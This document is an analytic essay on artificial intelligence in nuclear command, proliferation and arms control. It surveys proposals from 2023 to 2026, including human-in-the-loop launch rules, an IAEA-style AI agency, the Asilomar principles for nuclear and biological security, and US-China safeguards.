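The usual answer to these dangers is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person must approve the decision. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing nuclear launches. Under that agreement, a person could still authorize a launch based on bad information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the agreement encouraging and warns that AI used throughout nuclear command and beyond it may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

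NTI (2025) studied the problem through interviews with 32 experts. The study grew out of concern among NTI's science advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make the information people use less reliable. Their concern extends beyond the military's own systems, since a leader who has watched a convincing fake video of an attack could approve a launch even with every human safeguard in place.

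Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thinks the literature has become too negative. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he argues that the risk depends on the job. He considers a use less risky if

- little is at stake and a mistake has minor consequences
- companies already pursue the same use commercially
- people have time to review the result
- there are clear criteria for judging whether it works
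- operators can isolate the system if it fails
- there are ways to limit the damage.

The list is easy to apply to extreme cases. Software that predicts which pump in a missile silo will need replacing does well on every item, since airlines use similar programs for engines, a mechanic can inspect the pump, and an unnecessary replacement costs little. Software that decides whether a missile attack is under way does badly on nearly all of them. A mistake could start a nuclear war, there is no commercial equivalent, people have only minutes to review the answer, and nobody can test the software on real attacks.

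Uses in the middle of Lin's list are harder to rate. A program that summarizes intelligence reports for a president's advisers looks like ordinary commercial office software. On a quiet day, an adviser can check the summary against the original reports. In a crisis, the adviser may not have time, so the same program moves from the safe end of the list toward the dangerous end even though its code hasn't changed. Planners would do better to rate each use by the worst conditions in which somebody might rely on it.

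Lin also argues that AI could strengthen human control in the right places, and that controlling access to nuclear weapons remains a high priority for the states that have them. He and Johnson agree more than their tones suggest. Johnson warns about planners who trust AI too much, and those planners could use Lin's list to see where they should not trust it. Because Lin doubts that countries could verify an international agreement, he puts more emphasis on what each government can do about its own systems.

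In September 2026 NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reported that AI was already being integrated into nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks needed to manage it. NTI wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out a fail-safe review, which looks for ways the country's own systems could lead to a mistaken or unauthorized launch. Governments may need to start these reviews soon, and they can do so without trusting their rivals or opening their command posts to them.

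### Hiding weapons programs and finding them

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), by David Allison and Stephen Herzog in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others detect the work. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Allison and Herzog credit a robust nonproliferation system with containing the spread. They fear that AI, though it can improve monitoring, could give the advantage to states hiding their work, partly by supplying knowledge that a small program would otherwise have to get from experts.

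Allison and Herzog base their argument on a mathematical model that simulates how an index comparing technologies that help a proliferator with those that help detection changes over time. In the model, AI makes the technologies that help a proliferator grow along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off, while detection improves in steps. If those technologies advance faster than detection, there is a growing period in which nobody can be sure of noticing a secret program. Allison and Herzog conclude that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the technologies that help proliferators.

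The conclusion follows from the assumed shapes, and the one assumed for detection is open to doubt. An international inspectorate moves in steps because member states must agree on budgets and new powers, but open-source groups can move faster. C4ADS and NTI completed their whole trial in two years, and they could replace their software with a better model whenever one appeared. If monitors adopt AI about as quickly as proliferators do, most of the gap in the simulations should disappear.

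The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has argued that AI may do little to change the balance. The physical demands of a bomb program are a good reason to take this view seriously. A chatbot can explain how a centrifuge works, but a state still has to obtain the metal, make rotors that survive very high speeds and find enough uranium. Tacit knowledge matters here, as it does in biology. Each purchase also gives others another chance to notice the program. Montgomery's view has some historical support too, because the number of nuclear-armed states has not grown since North Korea's first test in 2006, even though computing power and technical information have become much cheaper. The supercomputers that Russia bought in the 1990s are not a clear exception, because Johnston's evidence did not show that they led to an improved warhead.

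History is weaker evidence about AI than it would be about another generation of faster computers. Earlier machines did calculations for people who already knew what to calculate, while current models can also find mistakes in a design and suggest what to try next. Politics also explains much of that history, since many states that could build a bomb have decided not to. For the next few years, Montgomery's view still seems more likely to be right, mainly because AI has so far done little to make the buildings and materials easier to hide. That view would seem much weaker if AI began to solve the manufacturing problems too, because a weapons program that could make its own parts would leave fewer purchases for software to detect.

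## Arms control as a model for governing AI, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, three OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed that international inspectors eventually check the most advanced AI projects, as they already check nuclear sites. "We are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA," they wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, the authority would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how companies deployed and secured them. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman also suggested an alternative, a project set up by major governments that existing AI efforts could join.

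The comparison spread quickly. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Altman suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US agency that licenses reactors.

Ian Stewart, the director of CNS's Washington office, responded within weeks, though in the Bulletin and not in CNS's own journal. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) agreed that IAEA safeguards give confidence that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but doubted that the same approach would suit AI. Later that month, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) complained that the parallel with nuclear weapons was distorting the whole conversation about regulation. By November, according to the James Martin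 Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), its staff were talking to technology companies about a more modest measure, testing whether the companies' models could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

### What an inspector could count

The IAEA analogy works better for the chips that run AI than for the models themselves.

| | Nuclear material | AI models | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
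| Scarcity | Scarce, slow and costly to make | The best are costly to train, but many others are free to download | Few companies can make the best ones, but they sell millions |
| Copying | Impossible | Quick, cheap and exact | Very hard without an advanced factory |
| Ownership | Governments and licensed companies | Mostly private companies | Mostly private companies |
| What an inspector could measure | Weight, radiation and type of material | Performance on tests, or whether a file matches a declared one | Number, location and electricity use |

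The biggest problem with applying arms control to AI is that models can be copied. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so an inspector can detect a theft by weighing what is in a store and comparing it with the records. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, and whoever has the copy can make as many more as they like.

Private ownership matters less than critics suggest, since OPCW inspectors already visit private chemical plants. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* lists the dominance of private companies among the reasons the nuclear model may not fit, and also mentions the lack of any established path by which AI could destroy the world. OPCW inspectors, however, have an agreed list of chemicals to look for, and no such list exists for AI. Even with a list, civilian and military uses would be hard to separate. Asialink's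 *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* contrasts the fairly clear line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons with AI, where one model can both advance science and help to kill people.

Inspectors could count chips, but limits based on computing power can become outdated. In the 1990s, the US government repeatedly had to raise the thresholds in its supercomputer controls as ordinary machines got faster. A limit on AI training has an additional problem, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous ability takes 100 units of computing today, that an authority inspects every project using at least 100, and that the requirement halves each year. After five years the same ability takes 100/2⁵, or about three units, so the project falls below the threshold for inspection. The authority could lower its threshold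 to three, but it would then have to inspect far more companies.

NPT members that accept IAEA inspections get access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that it is harder to exclude others from AI than from nuclear technology. If so, an AI agency would have less to offer in return for inspections, because a country that refused them could still download a good model.

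The same commentary compares AI to physics PhDs, who also make it easier for a country to build weapons but are not regulated like weapons. The comparison is weak because AI models, unlike people, can be copied, and a company can run millions of copies.

 

### Asilomar in 1975 and 2026

In 2026 the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) tried to build agreement on restraint without proposing an agency. On April 8 and 9 it brought more than 100 experts from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies to the Asilomar conference grounds in California. The day before the meeting began, Anthropic had restricted public access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Writing for CNS, the organizers complained that companies had often stopped short of restricting their own valuable models. They wanted a standing forum where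 developers, who see new abilities first, and weapons experts, who can judge the danger, would decide together what to limit.

The location is a reminder of the February 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Leading biologists had asked colleagues to pause some experiments. The participants agreed to resume most of them, with stricter containment for riskier work. The US National Institutes of Health then turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

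The 1975 Asilomar conference is a less encouraging precedent than the name suggests. The biologists had already paused the experiments in question, and a government agency could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. CNS has no such power over AI companies. The 1975 organizers also left biological warfare off the agenda, but it is half the subject of the new process. The 50th-anniversary Asilomar conference may be a closer successor. Crook and Pannu (2026) report that more than 100 researchers there endorsed controls on the data used to train biological AI models. That proposal is narrower, and a developer would know how to comply with it.

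Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published seven principles in June:

1. AI must strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
2. People must keep meaningful control over nuclear use, with the ability to review and override AI even when time is short.
3. AI governance must support nonproliferation and stability, including through limits on behavior and better crisis communication.
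4. Developers must assess dangerous abilities before release and accept more oversight as risks grow.
5. AI used for monitoring must meet existing standards of evidence, protect privacy and leave people accountable.
6. Governance must include all countries and share AI's benefits.
7. AI must not spread disinformation about these weapons or help anyone attack nuclear and biological facilities.

The five members of the conference secretariat adopted these principles after the discussions, so the principles are not a pledge by the companies or governments that attended.

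The second principle requires that authorities be able to audit the logic of any AI involved in nuclear decision support. But Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people generally cannot understand the internal workings of advanced machine learning. Taken literally, the principle would therefore keep most modern AI out of that work. It would also allow new surveillance and command systems only if exercises and simulations show that they reduce the risk of nuclear use.

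### Acting before the technology settles

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, published in the magazine Arms Control Today, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write regulations, and that a decision to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. They therefore call for a new process in which governments, companies and security experts shape the technology together before early choices become hard to reverse.

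Early limits on weapons have a mixed record. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) counts the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a success, partly because it is narrow and still lets armies use lasers that dazzle temporarily. Attempts in the early 20th century to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed when complying proved hard in wartime. The Asilomar principles are much broader than the laser ban, so somebody would have to turn them into specific rules before a government or company could clearly break one.

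### Herzog's essay and the proposed pilot

The journal's own contribution is Stephen Herzog's essay *From Proliferation to Restraint*, which takes what he calls a "process-based approach" to AI and WMD. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) describes the essay in one sentence, as an account of the many ways AI is reshaping the politics of WMD. That sentence does not define "process-based" or list any steps, and CNS highlights no other governance article from the special issue.

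The Asilomar documents, which Herzog helped write, suggest what the term may mean. A traditional arms control treaty fixes what states may have or do, and changing it usually takes another negotiation, while a process sets out how people will keep making decisions. Under the Asilomar proposals, a developer would assess a model before release, a forum of companies and outside experts would consider what the model could do, and the participants would revise their practices as models improved. Such a process could keep up with AI much better than a treaty, but it would also be much easier to leave. A company that delayed a release could lose customers to one that did not.

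Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng had earlier called for a framework that treats the AI industry's effect on international security as a global externality, a cost that falls on outsiders, like pollution (Arms Control Association, 2025). The idea suggests that making companies pay for the risks they impose on others is one way to deal with the competitive problem. The fourth Asilomar principle moves in this direction by calling for legal and financial obligations that reflect the danger.

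In the Bulletin, Herzog has also proposed a much smaller project, a six-month pilot in which the United States and China would test whether AI can better protect civilian nuclear materials and facilities from theft, sabotage and terrorism. Both governments want to stop terrorists from getting nuclear material, and neither would have to open its weapons sites.

The United States and China have worked together on nuclear security before. Thorpe describes a training center in Beijing that the two countries agreed in January 2011 to build and that opened in 2016. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives another reason to start small. Earlier contacts helped the United States share with the Soviet Union technology for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, while a lack of such contacts hindered similar cooperation with China.

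Six months is too short to learn whether AI prevents theft, because real thefts are rare. The pilot could still measure how often the software detects staged intrusions and how many false alarms it raises. The pilot might be worth the cost even if it only got technical staff in both countries used to working together.

### Lin's objection

Lin thinks governments are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements on AI in nuclear weapons because they could not verify compliance. Past treaties limited things that satellites could see, such as submarines and missile silos. AI work happens indoors, mostly for civilian purposes. Even an inspector inside the building could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code it was running, and a determined cheat could disguise the code's purpose.

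Paul Nitze's standard for verification, detecting a significant violation in time to respond, would be hard to meet for software. A state needs months or years to build a field of missile silos, but it might replace a program in minutes, so an inspector who approved the software one day would know little about what was running the next. Counting chips would not help much either, because a program used in nuclear command might need only a few.

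Some critics oppose such agreements for reasons other than verification. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, finds that states have almost never given up weapons they still valued. This history is a serious obstacle to limits on AI that finds submarines or plans attacks. It matters less for a ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch. Lin himself notes that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer that decision, so a state would lose little by promising not to do it.

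### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty. Their 2026 conference, which ended in May, was the third in a row to end without consensus. Perry World House (2026) reports that the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles but still could not get agreement. According to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), the conference also failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

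This failure is only weak evidence that governments cannot agree about AI, because the final dispute was ostensibly over language on Iran. It is better evidence against using this forum, where every member must agree and a quarrel about one country can block a paragraph on AI that nobody opposes. The sixth Asilomar principle lists the NPT as one of the frameworks for international cooperation, so the failure is also a problem for CNS's approach.

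Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, describes earlier discussions of AI at NPT meetings as vague and expects resistance to any talk of nuclear command. Alvira would start with how AI can help IAEA inspectors, which seems more achievable but would leave the most dangerous uses for later.

### Limits on conduct

Perry World House thinks skeptics overstate the obstacles. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years even if AI changes every few months. Commercial testing standards are also partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a secret military program. The point about slow adoption is convincing for early-warning networks, which take years to replace, but less so for office software that staff officers can start using the week it comes out.

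CNAS adds that verification does not always require inspectors. States sometimes rely on their own intelligence, and occasionally restrain themselves without a written agreement. Rules about conduct can be easier to check than rules about possession. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other, and a captain could see when the other side broke the rules.

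In September 2026, a group of US and Chinese security experts proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists three: putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over major cyberattacks, and opening a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The group's work helps inform official talks, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that AI was also on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House that month.

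These proposals differ a lot in how easy they would be to check. A government might detect an intrusion into its nuclear network but not know who was responsible. It would have even more trouble telling whether a person had approved a cyberattack, because the attack could look the same either way. The hotline needs no inspection, and either side can test it by calling, but it works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
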